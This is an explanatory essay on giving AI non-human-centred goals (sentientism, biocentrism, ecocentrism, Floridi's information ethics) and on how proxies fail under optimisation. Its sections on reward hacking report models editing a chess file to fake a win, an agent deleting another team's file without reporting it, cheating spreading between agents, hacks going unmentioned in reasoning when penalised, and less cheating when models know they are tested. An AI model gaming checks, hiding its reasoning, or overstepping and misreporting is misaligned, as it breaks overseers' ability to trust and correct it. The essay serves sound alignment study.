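# Information ethics, biocentrism, ecocentrism and sentientism as goals for advanced AI

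## What would it mean to give an AI a goal not centred on humans?

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems reliably pursue the right goals. Nearly all of this work defines the right goals by what people ask for, what they want, or what is good for them. Some philosophers, though, think value also lies in every being that can feel, in every living thing, in ecosystems and species, or in everything that exists. If any of them is right, an AI could serve people perfectly and still neglect other things that have value.

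Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, splits the problem of AI alignment into a technical part, how to build values into a machine so that it reliably acts on them, and a normative part, which values to build in. Even human-centred goals differ. An AI could follow a person's instructions literally, do what the person intended, satisfy the preferences revealed by the person's behaviour, or promote the person's interests. These goals can conflict. For example, a smoker who tells an AI assistant to order cigarettes has given an instruction that satisfies a preference but damages an interest. Gabriel also suggests that an AI may need limits that protect the interests of sentient beings in general, not only humans.

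Gabriel doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", that engineers could solve the technical part first and load whatever values they liked afterwards. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train AI, a system tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to maximise a numerical reward. This method suits a moral theory on which agents should produce as much good as possible, but it is harder to fit to a theory of rights or duties, on which some acts are wrong however much good they produce. Theories that value non-humans come in both kinds, so the choice of theory partly determines the engineering problem.

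### Value for its own sake

Edwin Pister, a biologist at the California Department of Fish and Game, worked for years to save the Devil's Hole pupfish, a thumb-sized desert fish threatened by farm businesses pumping groundwater. People kept asking him what good the fish was. He eventually replied, "What good are you?", as the environmental philosopher J. Baird Callicott recounts in *Intrinsic Value in Nature*. Most people believe they would still have a claim to life even if they were useful to nobody. That is, they believe they have intrinsic value, the value a thing has for its own sake. Instrumental value is the value a thing has as a means to something else, as a shovel has for digging.

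A moral patient is a being or thing whose interests or good count morally in their own right. It need not be a moral agent, someone who can reason about right and wrong and be held responsible for what they do. A newborn baby, for example, is a moral patient but not a moral agent. Callicott argues that Immanuel Kant in effect treated only moral agents as moral patients, and that this would exclude infants and people with severe dementia from moral consideration, along with the pupfish.

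The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* (2002) distinguishes two versions of anthropocentrism. The strong version holds that only humans have intrinsic value, while the weak version holds that other things have some, but so much less that human interests nearly always take priority. A strong anthropocentrist can still object to beating a dog, but only for a reason like Kant's, that cruelty to dogs may harden a person towards people. In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley tested strong anthropocentrism with a story about the last man on Earth, who sets about eliminating every other living thing before he dies. Routley expected readers to find this wrong even though no human is left to suffer from it, and took that as a sign that they already value some non-human things for their own sake.

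Humans can give an AI a goal that is not centred on humans. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* grants that every theory of value is human-centred in one sense, because as far as anyone knows, only humans reflect on ethics. But anthropocentrism is a claim about who has moral standing, which does not depend on who wrote the theory. The philosopher Paul Taylor wrote in 1981, in a passage that Callicott quotes, that humans must do the valuing, yet "the value so ascribed is not human value". Callicott (2002), in *The Pragmatic Power and Promise of Theoretical Environmental Ethics*, treats "value" as a verb with a subject and an object. The subject may be a person while the object is a pupfish, or even an old worn-out shoe. In the same way, an engineer who programs an AI to protect pupfish has given it a goal about fish, even though a human wrote it.

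Philosophers disagree over whether value would exist in a world without anyone to value things. Callicott thinks it would not. Holmes Rolston, another founder of environmental ethics, thinks that a plant defending its own life values something, even without a mind. The dispute affects whether a goal not centred on humans could be correct or only chosen, but people on either side could agree to give an AI the same goal.

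### Four theories and a marsh

Much of the argument for recognising more moral patients follows a pattern that Callicott traces back to Kant. Proponents identify a property that gives its owner intrinsic value, then count everything that has it as a moral patient. For Kant, that property was reason. If a less demanding property is used instead, more things qualify.

Sentientists hold that all and only sentient beings, those capable of experiences that feel good or bad, are moral patients. Peter Singer, the best-known defender of this view, argues for equal consideration of interests rather than equal treatment. For example, a pig has a strong interest in avoiding pain but no interest in voting. Most people believe that an oak tree has no experiences, and if they are right, it has no moral standing of its own under sentientism.

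Biocentrists hold that every living organism, including an oak, has a good of its own that deserves moral respect, whether or not it is aware of anything. Taylor called organisms "teleological centers of life", meaning that each one is organised around its own growth, survival and reproduction. Sunlight is good for an oak, much as worming is good for a cat that doesn't understand the treatment.

Ecocentrism is the view that wholes such as ecosystems, species or the biosphere have intrinsic value. Its main source is the American forester Aldo Leopold, who in 1949 proposed judging an action by whether it tends to protect the "integrity, stability, and beauty" of the natural community, which for him included soils and waters as well as plants and animals. An ecocentrist can explain why the last surviving panda matters more than a pet cat, which is hard to do if only individual animals count.

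Information ethics, developed by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, is the most inclusive of these views. Floridi describes everything that exists as information and gives all of it some minimal intrinsic value, so a rock or a database has some value, as a panda does. In *Nonhuman Value*, Owe, Baum and Coeckelbergh (2022) coin the word "omnism" for such theories.

Suppose an AI has to rule on an application to drain a marsh and build a data centre, a warehouse of the kind of computers that AI systems run on. Such applications are common enough. In June 2026 Michigan regulators were reviewing a Google project that would destroy 13.55 acres of wetland in a county that had already lost 90% of its wetlands (Planet Detroit, 2026). The developers proposed to compensate by buying wetland mitigation credits and creating new stream channels. In January the state had allowed an Oracle and OpenAI project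 to destroy about 9 acres, according to an earlier Planet Detroit (2026) report.

An AI with a strictly human-centred goal would compare what people gain from the computing with what they lose. The Michigan wetlands absorb floodwater in a county with a history of serious floods, so the loss could be large. But if other flood defences protected the same people equally well, and nobody missed the view or the birds, the AI would have little reason to reject the project.

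At the site of a proposed data center in Indiantown, Florida, with 200 acres of wetland, water officials saw wood storks, sandhill cranes and gopher tortoises, according to WPTV's *Proposed data center in Indiantown would impact wetlands and protected species*. A sentientist AI would give direct weight to the animals' suffering but not to the wetland itself. *The Nature of the Value of Nature*, an essay in environmental philosophy, presents this as an advantage, because concern for sentient beings supplies plenty of non-human value without the need to explain how unfeeling things could have it. If all the animals could be moved to equally good homes, the AI would therefore have little remaining objection to destroying the wetland. It would also need to know whether anything running on the data center's computers could feel.

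A biocentrist AI would also give moral weight to the sedges, the algae and the microbes in the mud. If it followed Taylor, mitigation credits would not answer its objection, because a plant that dies on the site gains nothing from another plant growing elsewhere. Taylor also ranks the basic interests of other organisms above the non-basic interests of humans, so the decision might depend on whether people need the computing or only want it.

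For an ecocentrist AI, the main loss would be the marsh. Rescuing the cranes would barely reduce that loss, which would be worse because nine tenths of the county's wetland had already gone. A working replacement might make up for part of it. The AI would also have to decide which state of the land to defend. Earlier owners of an Amazon data centre site ditched and drained the land and grew mint there, but Hoosier Environmental Council (2026), an Indiana campaign group, argues that it is still in essence a large wetland of the old Grand Kankakee Marsh. Ecocentrists could disagree about whether the site is farmland or a damaged marsh that should be repaired.

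The implications of information ethics are the hardest to predict. The marsh, its soil and its water all count morally, but so would the data centre. Owe and colleagues report that Floridi favours both protecting and expanding the information content of the universe. Whether the data centre would expand it depends on what Floridi means by information.

None of the theories rules out draining the marsh just because something in it has intrinsic value. States imprison some humans even though humans have intrinsic value. Callicott, following the philosopher Warwick Fox, argues that intrinsic value shifts the burden of proof. If the marsh is only a resource, its defenders must show why people would do better to leave it alone, but if it has value of its own, the developer must justify draining it.

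### Value in subjects and value in objects

Owe and colleagues draw two distinctions among theories of non-human value, one of which is between subject-based and object-based theories. A subject-based theory aims to satisfy the moral views of some population, whatever they are, as a democracy does with its voters. If one voter values ecosystems for their own sake and another values handkerchiefs, then ecosystems and handkerchiefs both acquire some standing. An object-based theory treats something as valuable regardless of how many people agree. Sentientism, biocentrism, ecocentrism and information ethics are all object-based as described here. Sentientism values wellbeing, biocentrism values life, ecocentrism values species and ecosystems, and information ethics values everything.

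Many proposals for human-centred alignment are subject-based, and so they do not shut non-humans out. In a Swedish survey that Owe and colleagues cite, only 4% of adults gave the welfare of animals no intrinsic value at all. An AI that followed the views of Swedes would therefore give animals some weight, and would stop if Swedes changed their minds. An AI with an object-based target would go on protecting the marsh even if everyone living near it wanted it gone. That is the attraction of such a target and also what makes it alarming. (A human-centred target can be object-based too, if the AI promotes what is good for people whether or not they want it.)

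The other distinction is between natural and artificial things. The new stream channels in Michigan would be artificial parts of an ecosystem. An ecocentrist who values nature untouched by humans may think them worthless, while one who values webs of relationships and support for life could value them much like the originals. Similarly, if organisms matter because they pursue their own good, a computer program that did the same might matter too. Owe and colleagues treat the distinction as a convenience, since people have altered so much of what we call nature. It still matters in practice for an AI's designers, because a capable AI could manufacture artificial organisms or minds in enormous numbers, and its goal has to specify whether they count.

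### What the designers cannot leave to the machine

Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers cannot avoid deciding what is valuable by building a very intelligent AI and choosing to "let the AI figure it out". He mainly discusses proposals for an AI to follow the combined values of society. One of these is coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI do what humans would agree to want if they knew more and thought longer. Each such proposal requires designers to make three decisions before the AI can start.

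Standing is the question of who counts. Candidates include existing people, children, future generations, animals, plants, ecosystems and AIs. Someone must choose the first members of any procedure for deciding who counts before it can begin. For example, women in the United States gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, calls it circular to settle standing by appeal to society's values, because those values depend on who belongs to the society.

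Measurement means finding out what is good for the entities that count morally, or what they value. This is difficult even for humans. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people weigh the future against the present, in which the annual discount rate ran from minus 6% to infinity. At minus 6% a future benefit is worth more than the same benefit now, and at infinity it is worth nothing. Much of the spread appears to come from different methods. Researchers can watch a crane's behaviour or scan its brain, though they must guess at what the results mean. A sedge has no brain to scan, and a rock has barely any behaviour to watch. For these, Baum sees little alternative to having humans speak on their behalf, much as a trusted friend votes for someone who is absent, although this brings back the human judgement that the goal was supposed to look past. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's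 *From AI for People to AI for the World and the Universe* recommends research on such arrangements.

Aggregation is the question of how to combine the results into one ranking of possible actions. If every organism had an equal vote, bacteria would outvote all other organisms. Weighting votes by cognitive sophistication would prevent this, but it would let any AI more sophisticated than humans decide the outcome. Anyone with enough hardware could also copy an AI, and each copy might have a claim to a vote.

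Replacing voting with a fixed goal removes only some of the difficulties. Baum's examples of fixed goals are the welfare of all sentient beings and the fitness of ecosystems, but someone must still decide which beings are sentient, what fitness is, and how much of it in one place makes up for a loss in another. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik distinguish social aggregation, which combines the views of different parties, from moral aggregation, which combines different values within a single judgement and allows for uncertainty about the facts. An AI with a fixed ecocentric goal might never consult anyone, but it would still need moral aggregation to weigh a marsh against a forest.

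### Three tests for a target

In *Artificial Intelligence Needs Environmental Ethics*, Baum and Owe (2023) favour taking non-humans into account but warn that alternatives to human-centred alignment may be hard to implement. Whether any of the four theories could serve as an AI's goal depends on the answers to three questions.

It is unclear whether anyone can specify a goal not centred on humans. A specification has to settle which things have moral standing, how to measure their good and how to combine those measurements, in terms that a machine can apply to cases its designers never saw. Leopold's criterion of "beauty" may be clear enough to guide a thoughtful forester but too vague for a computer to use in choosing which of two marshes to save.

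A theory might support a sensible choice in the marsh case and still give its highest score to an unrecognisable planet. The marsh case compares only two familiar outcomes, a wetland and a building, but a powerful AI could search through vastly more possibilities, including ones that no philosopher had in mind.

Human-centred goals for AI face the same specification problems and can also go badly wrong. A flaw in ecocentrism, for example, is therefore a reason to prefer a human-centred goal only if that goal does better on the same point. The comparison also depends on how much an AI that simply did what people want would protect animals, plants and ecosystems.

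## Why can a good-sounding goal produce a terrible outcome?

An AI cannot act on "the health of the marsh" until someone turns that phrase into something a computer can measure. Suppose the managers of a nature reserve choose the number of cranes. Cranes need shallow water, food and quiet nesting sites, so a marsh with many cranes is usually healthy. The crane count is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real target. A ranger who wants to raise the count will probably block a drainage ditch or keep dogs away from the nests, and both would help the marsh. A powerful AI could consider many more options. It might destroy the marsh and replace it with heated sheds, where it could keep more cranes on pellets than any marsh could support.

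A good-sounding goal can produce a terrible outcome through perverse optimisation, which means scoring highly on a stated goal in a way that defeats its point. People replace something they value with a proxy, which they choose because the two go together in ordinary conditions. Strong optimisation then moves the world into conditions where they no longer go together. This can happen even if nobody makes an obvious mistake and the AI does not malfunction.

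### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the target plus some random error, so selecting for high scores also selects for large errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will probably be better than average, but not by as much as their height suggests. If error and true quality vary equally and both follow a bell curve, a candidate who scores 4 points above average will typically be only 2 points better than average. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also the mildest form of Goodhart's law, because a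 higher score still means a better result on average, and a statistician can correct for the exaggeration.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of pushing a measure too far depends on how likely very large gaps between the measure and the true goal are. The paper calls it the weak form of Goodhart's law when pushing too far is merely useless, and the strong form when it damages the goal. The strong form can occur when very large gaps are rare but not rare enough to ignore.

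Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches conditions unlike any in which people checked the proxy. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in a hurricane because the wind exceeds the speeds it was built for, so the reading no longer predicts the damage as it usually does. The crane sheds are another example. *Embedded Agency* points out that extremal failures are hard to anticipate because the change can be sudden. A small trial may therefore go well and give no warning.

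In causal Goodhart, acting on the proxy changes its relation to the target. An engineer might build windmills wherever a model predicts strong wind, but enough windmills in one area will slow the wind. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar possibility for language models. Long answers may tend to be better because they contain more information, so a program that scores answers may learn to favour length. A language model trained for high scores would then write longer answers that are no better.

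Adversarial Goodhart involves a second agent with its own aims. In a well-known story, which may not be true, British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. An AI can exploit its scoring in a similar way if its training has led it to pursue high scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not study this variant because language models in 2022 were too weak to manipulate their own scoring, though newer models can.

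### What happens to anything the goal leaves out

A proxy can also be accurate about everything it measures and still omit something important. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this problem mathematically. In the model, people value several attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is always better. The attributes compete for resources, and none can fall below its own minimum. An AI maximizes a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and omits the rest, and nobody corrects the proxy or switches the AI off.

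If the AI's changes settle into a final state, every attribute omitted from its goal provably ends up at its minimum. Suppose one omitted attribute were still above its minimum. The AI could reduce it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute that counts, and raise its score, so the state would not be final.

In an invented example, an AI divides 100 units of resources among a reserve's birds, fish, plants and soil life. The reserve's true value is the sum of the square roots of the four amounts, so each extra unit a group receives does less good than the one before. The proxy includes only the square roots for birds and fish. At the start, birds and fish have 10 units each, and plants and soil life have 40 each.

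| Birds and fish (each) | Plants and soil life (each) | Proxy score | True value with square roots | True value with logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 6.3 | 19.0 | 12.0 |
| 25 | 25 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 12.9 |
| 49 | 1 | 14.0 | 16.0 | 7.8 |
| 49.99 | 0.01 | 14.1 | 14.3 | −1.4 |
| 50 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 | no lower limit |

At first, as the AI moves resources to the birds and fish, the score and the true value rise together, until the even split gives the highest possible true value, 20. After that the score keeps rising while the true value falls to about 14, with nothing left for the plants or the soil life. Someone who checked only the first half of the process would conclude that the proxy was good. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern in their example of a system that recommends content. Its proxy included advertising revenue and the quality of engagement but left out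 the diversity of the content and the wellbeing of the community. Overall value rose, levelled off and then fell, and it eventually fell whichever two attributes the proxy included.

With square roots, the damage is limited because an attribute that has disappeared contributes zero. The last column uses natural logarithms instead. The logarithm of a number close to zero is a large negative number, so the true value falls without limit as the plants and soil life run out. This better describes things that people or ecosystems cannot do without, such as breathable air, which no quantity of fish can replace. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also worked out when losses of this kind are certain. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough for this to matter.

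An incomplete proxy can sometimes leave things better than they were. If the birds had started with 97 units and everything else with 1, the true value would have been about 12.8, and the AI would have raised it to 14.1. The assumption that attributes compete is also doubtful for a real marsh, where fish depend on plants and plants depend on soil. An AI that counted only fish would look after the plants, at least until it found a way to feed fish that took fewer resources. A more capable AI would find more of these substitutes, so the assumption becomes more realistic as AI improves. The result also depends on nobody intervening. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person who keeps revising the proxy can get steady improvement, provided the AI wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react.

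The model concerns what a human values, but the mathematics would be the same for any value. A goal that counts only human welfare omits cranes, even if they matter for their own sake, and a goal that counts only the health of ecosystems omits people, except where they affect ecosystems.

### Perverse instantiation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a related failure, "perverse instantiation", in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An AI satisfies the stated criteria of its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who wrote it. For example, an AI told to make people smile might paralyse their facial muscles into permanent grins. If the programmers instead ask it to make people happy, it might implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. The AI may understand that nobody wanted this, but it has no reason to act on that understanding, because its goal is to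 make people happy, not to do what the programmers had in mind.

A small version of this has already happened in chess. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, told models to win against Stockfish, a chess program far too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 never won a fair game. In 88% of its runs it hacked the environment, for instance by editing the file that stored the position of the pieces so that it showed a win for o3. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted hacks in 36% of its 123 runs.

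### Which targets are most exposed?

A bounty that pays the same amount for every dead cobra, with no cap, has three features that make a target easy to abuse.

First, the goal can be a total, so gains in one place can make up for losses in another. Ten thousand cranes in sheds could then outweigh the death of every wild crane. An AI told to keep each existing crane alive could not make that trade.

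A target with no upper bound is never complete, so an AI pursuing it always has a reason to take more land and electricity. An AI told to maintain 500 wild cranes would have much less reason to expand. A bound does not remove the danger entirely. Bostrom argues that an AI that has met a fixed quota might keep using resources to become slightly more certain that it has met it.

The outcome also depends on how easily the things counted as valuable can be made. If making new ones takes fewer resources than looking after existing ones, a strong optimiser will make new ones, and will choose the kind that takes the fewest resources and still counts. The total area of ancient forest has no obvious upper bound, but nobody can manufacture a 400-year-old oak, so the surest way to keep that total high is to leave old trees standing.

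A target with all three features rewards filling the available space with whatever counts towards it and is easiest to make. Computer files, microbes and perhaps simple digital minds are easy to make in bulk, which is a problem for information ethics, biocentrism and sentientism if an AI treats them as totals to maximise. Species and old ecosystems are harder to copy. Human-centred goals can have the same problem. Total human happiness has no upper bound, and it would have all three features if computers could run happy human minds.

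### Do current models exploit their scoring?

AI engineers call it reward hacking when a system cheats to get a high score without doing the job. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by an AI safety firm, tracks how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In results from November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. One agent in these tests, assigned to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it. The other team's needs were an omitted attribute, much like the plants in the reserve.

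Telling models not to cheat helps, but not enough. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity puzzles. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. For four models, adding instructions increased cheating. Some of the remaining cheating also took a new form, with models searching the test's own computer systems instead of looking up answers online.

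Cheating can also spread between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with more than 20,000 agents. The agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted. A third cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate get away with cheating, 94% cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% cheated.

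Penalizing a sign of cheating can make that sign less reliable, as Google's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon shows. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it to catch cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that in one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning. Language about hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). This was a small run and not part of any released model, but in a similar run without pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

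It is unclear whether the problem grows as models improve. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports that models find more of these exploits as they become more capable, and that the habit carries over to new tasks. But Gray Swan's lowest rates came from some of the most capable models available. Part of the improvement may come from models recognising that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added one line stating that it was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's hardly changed. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one task.

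### Can models learn values from language instead?

Bostrom's examples involve an AI with one fixed, written goal, whereas modern language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, including much about what people value and why. A model asked how to make people smile will not suggest paralysing their faces, and it could explain why sheds full of cranes are no substitute for a marsh. This largely answers the worry that an AI would misunderstand a simple request. It also makes omissions less likely, because ordinary language covers far more of what people care about than any short formula.

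But a model can understand a goal without being motivated by it. Developers still train language models with numerical scores, and the models in Kouremetis's tests cheated despite plain instructions not to. A model's understanding of a goal, learned from language, is also approximate. People have written a lot about marshes and farm animals, but much less about artificial organisms or a planet redesigned for the benefit of microbes. A powerful AI could create situations in which human writing is a poor guide, which is another example of extremal Goodhart.

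A better grasp of language helps even less if the terrible outcome follows from the goal itself. Suppose an AI's designers tell it to maximise the total amount of some kind of value, and the most efficient way to do that is to cover the Earth with tiny things that each have a little of it. An AI that does so has understood the instruction correctly. To prevent this outcome, the designers would have to change the theory behind the goal, or give the AI some reason not to do everything the theory recommends.

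## Could an AI be told to protect and enrich all information?

Information ethics began as an attempt to give computer ethics, the study of the moral problems that computers create, a philosophical foundation. Someone who breaks into a bank's computer or wipes a database may hurt no identifiable person. In *Information ethics*, Floridi (1999) argued that theories about how people should treat each other cannot easily explain why such acts are wrong. He proposed that the information itself has a moral claim, and extended this to everything that exists, arguing that anything can be described as information. The theory may look like the easiest of the four to program into an AI because it takes much of its vocabulary from computing.

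### Everything as an information object

In *Information Ethics, its Nature and Scope*, Floridi imagines overhearing a conversation about an unnamed vehicle. Anne, a collector, says it has an anti-theft device and has had only one owner. Ben, who tinkers in his spare time, notices that the engine is not the original. Carole, an economist, mentions the cost of spare parts. Each uses a different "level of abstraction", which Floridi defines as a finite set of features an observer takes into account. A higher level includes fewer features, so its descriptions fit more things. Their remarks could be true of a car, a motorcycle or a plane.

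Floridi, in *On the Intrinsic Value of Information Objects and the Infosphere*, applies the method to a woman called Mary, whom an observer could describe as a particular person, a human being, an animal or a physical body. At the most abstract level she is an information object, a package of data about her state together with rules for how she behaves and responds. The idea comes from object-oriented programming, a common way of organising software. Floridi's simplest example is a chess pawn. Only its colour, position and permitted moves matter to the game, so players who lose the wooden piece can use a cork instead. Mary is not only an information object, just as she is not only the water and other chemicals in her body.

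The infosphere is the totality of information objects, together with their processes and relations. Floridi holds that each object has a "minimal, initial, overridable, equal right to exist and develop" in a way that suits its nature. This applies to paintings, stars, stones, dead ancestors, future generations and even ideas. Floridi therefore extends moral concern to everything, going further than Leopold, who had extended it to soils and waters.

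His main argument concerns a version of Mary who is brain-dead from birth. She will never think, choose or feel anything, yet most people believe it would be wrong to treat her body carelessly. A theory that values only reason cannot easily explain why. Once she is a corpse, a theory that values only living things cannot easily explain it either. Floridi concludes that her value must rest on something more basic, and proposes that it rests on her nature as an information object. He also challenges biocentrists to say why life should matter for its own sake if existence does not.

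Floridi uses "entropy" to mean any destruction or corruption of information objects, which harms the infosphere. Burning the only copy of a book destroys it, while tearing out pages corrupts it by removing some of its properties and leaving a lesser object.

### The four laws

Floridi states four moral laws, numbered from 0 to 3. As instructions to an agent, they are roughly:

- **Law 0, the null law:** do not cause entropy in the infosphere.
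- **Law 1:** prevent entropy in the infosphere.
- **Law 2:** remove entropy from the infosphere.
- **Law 3:** help the infosphere to flourish, by increasing the quantity, quality and variety of information.

The lower a law's number, the worse it is to break it. Wiping a unique database is therefore worse than failing to stop someone else from wiping it, and failing to create a new database is the least serious fault. An action deserves praise if it satisfies the null law and at least one of the others, and the best action satisfies all four.

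Hardly any real action meets this standard, since even cooking dinner destroys some vegetables. Floridi accepts that most good actions achieve only a positive balance, in which the information gained exceeds the entropy caused. But he also holds that no amount of good can make up for certain evils, such as torturing an innocent child.

An engineer could derive three different decision rules from Floridi's ethics. Suppose an AI could build a huge digital archive, but only by blasting away a unique rock formation. Under the ranking of laws, it should leave the rock alone, because destroying it would break the null law, while failing to build the archive would break only Law 3. If the AI instead weighs gains against losses, it should build whenever the archive adds more than the blasting removes. An absolute prohibition would decide the case only if the designers had listed rock formations among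 the things an AI must never destroy. Floridi does not say which rule should take priority, and a computer would need to be told even if a human reader may not.

### Can entropy be turned into a formula?

The balance looks most like something a computer could maximise, but it needs a unit for information and entropy. Replying to his critics in *Information Ethics*, Floridi (2008) rejects the two best-known candidates, the entropy of physics and the entropy of communication theory, and says that by entropy he means "Non-Being, or Nothingness". Programmers would still have to replace the word with something measurable, so it still matters what the standard measures would reward.

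In physics, entropy is roughly a measure of disorder among atoms and molecules. In Floridi's example, the entropy of a glass of iced water rises as the ice melts. The least disordered object possible is a perfect crystal close to absolute zero, so an AI that tried to minimise physical entropy would have a reason to freeze the marsh and its cranes.

In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced the entropy of communication theory, the average number of bits needed to record each symbol that a source produces. If the possible symbols have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. A fair coin produces 1 bit per toss, one that lands heads nine times in ten produces about 0.47, and one that always lands heads produces none. More entropy here means more information, which is close to the reverse of Floridi's usage. An AI that minimised Shannon entropy would replace every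 book with one endlessly repeated letter, and an AI that maximised it would replace every book with random letters. Floridi points out that a string of nonsense can contain as much information in this sense as a meaningful sentence.

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. It applies to a single object and needs no probabilities. A library of a million books, each with a million characters, takes up one terabyte. English text is so predictable that good compression programs can shrink it to a quarter of its size or less, so the library's complexity is at most about a quarter of a terabyte. A terabyte of coin tosses almost certainly cannot be shortened by more than 10 bits. There are 2ⁿ different files of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than 10 bits shorter, so fewer than one file in a thousand can be shortened by that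 much. An AI that maximised Kolmogorov complexity could therefore at least quadruple its score by overwriting the library with noise.

Minimising complexity would be no better, since a very short program can print a terabyte of zeros. Aiming for the library's level of complexity would not help either, because a file that is one quarter noise and three quarters zeros could have the same complexity and contain nothing worth reading.

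In the 1980s the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure of organised complexity called logical depth. An object's logical depth is the running time of the shortest program that produces it, or of one almost as short. The shortest program for random noise contains the noise and prints it, which is quick. A program that prints zeros is also quick. But a crane's genome evolved over a very long time, and a short program that produced it might have to retrace much of that history.

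| Measure | Terabyte of coin tosses | Terabyte of books | Terabyte of zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy per character | 8 bits | 2 bits or less | 0 bits |
| Kolmogorov complexity | about 1 terabyte | at most about a quarter of a terabyte | less than a kilobyte |
| Logical depth | low | probably high | low |

Logical depth is the only one of these measures that probably ranks the library above both the noise and the zeros. It is also hard to fake, because Bennett proved that a fast process is very unlikely to turn a shallow object into a deep one. Like the 400-year-old oak, a deep object can't easily be made in a hurry. But depth measures the computation behind an object, not whether the object is worth having. A computer that ran a pointless calculation for a century and stored the result could produce something very deep. An AI that maximised depth might therefore drain the marsh,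 build the data centre and use it to run the longest calculations it could find.

No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity or logical depth of every object, so an AI would have to use a proxy, such as the size of a file after compression. Simple programs can generate files that ordinary compressors can barely shrink, and these would get almost the highest possible score with almost no effort.

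### Counting objects and listing virtues

Floridi's laws protect objects, so a designer might skip these measures and count the objects instead. A simple count would reward copying. Floridi would not accept this, because he thinks it "just too silly" to call the destruction of an old copy of a database a moral crime. But he also imagines two Earths that are identical except that one has lost a unique database, and he judges the one that still has the database to be very slightly better.

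Counting only distinct objects would not help much. There are about 1.1 trillion different five-byte files, almost all of them worthless, and they would all fit on a single large hard disk.

What counts as one object is also unclear. The legal scholar Dan Burk complained that information ethics does not settle which data make up a given individual. Floridi replied that the question may have to stay partly open, for courts to decide case by case. He compared people to waves on a beach, which are plainly separate even though nobody could list the drops in each. He also noted in 2008 that nobody had found the exact definition of hill and mountain farming that the European Parliament had asked for in 2001. Judges can work with vague boundaries, but an AI scored on the number of objects would have a reason to exploit them, for instance by splitting a boulder and counting it as two objects.

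Floridi's closest thing to a specification is a list of 27 properties that make the infosphere flourish, most of them paired with an opposing form of entropy. The properties include accuracy, safety, order and accessibility. Floridi counts redundancy as a form of entropy, which would discourage pointless copying. A list is harder to game than a single number, but the items on this one conflict. It includes both confidentiality, which is paired with disclosure, and dissemination, which is paired with secrecy, so publishing a patient's medical records would both damage and improve the infosphere. Backups make data safer but more redundant. Floridi calls the list tentative and doesn't assign weights to the properties.

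### Doing nothing or building for ever

Taken alone, the null law favours an AI that does nothing, because nearly every action destroys something. It may be more useful as a limit on an AI that has some other goal. Laws 1 and 2 do require action, but some of it could be alarming. Floridi writes that an infosphere without any changes would contain no evil, and that a process can be bad even if nobody intended it. Rivers wearing away rocks and herons eating frogs could therefore count as bad, and the surest way to prevent all such losses would be to stop all change.

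Floridi does not want this. He points out that environmental ethics accepts culling and does not require anyone to feed wild carnivores a vegetarian diet, and says information ethics is "equally reasonable". But the laws do not contain this exception. Floridi relies on readers to see that leaving it out would be absurd, and an AI would need to share their sense of what is absurd.

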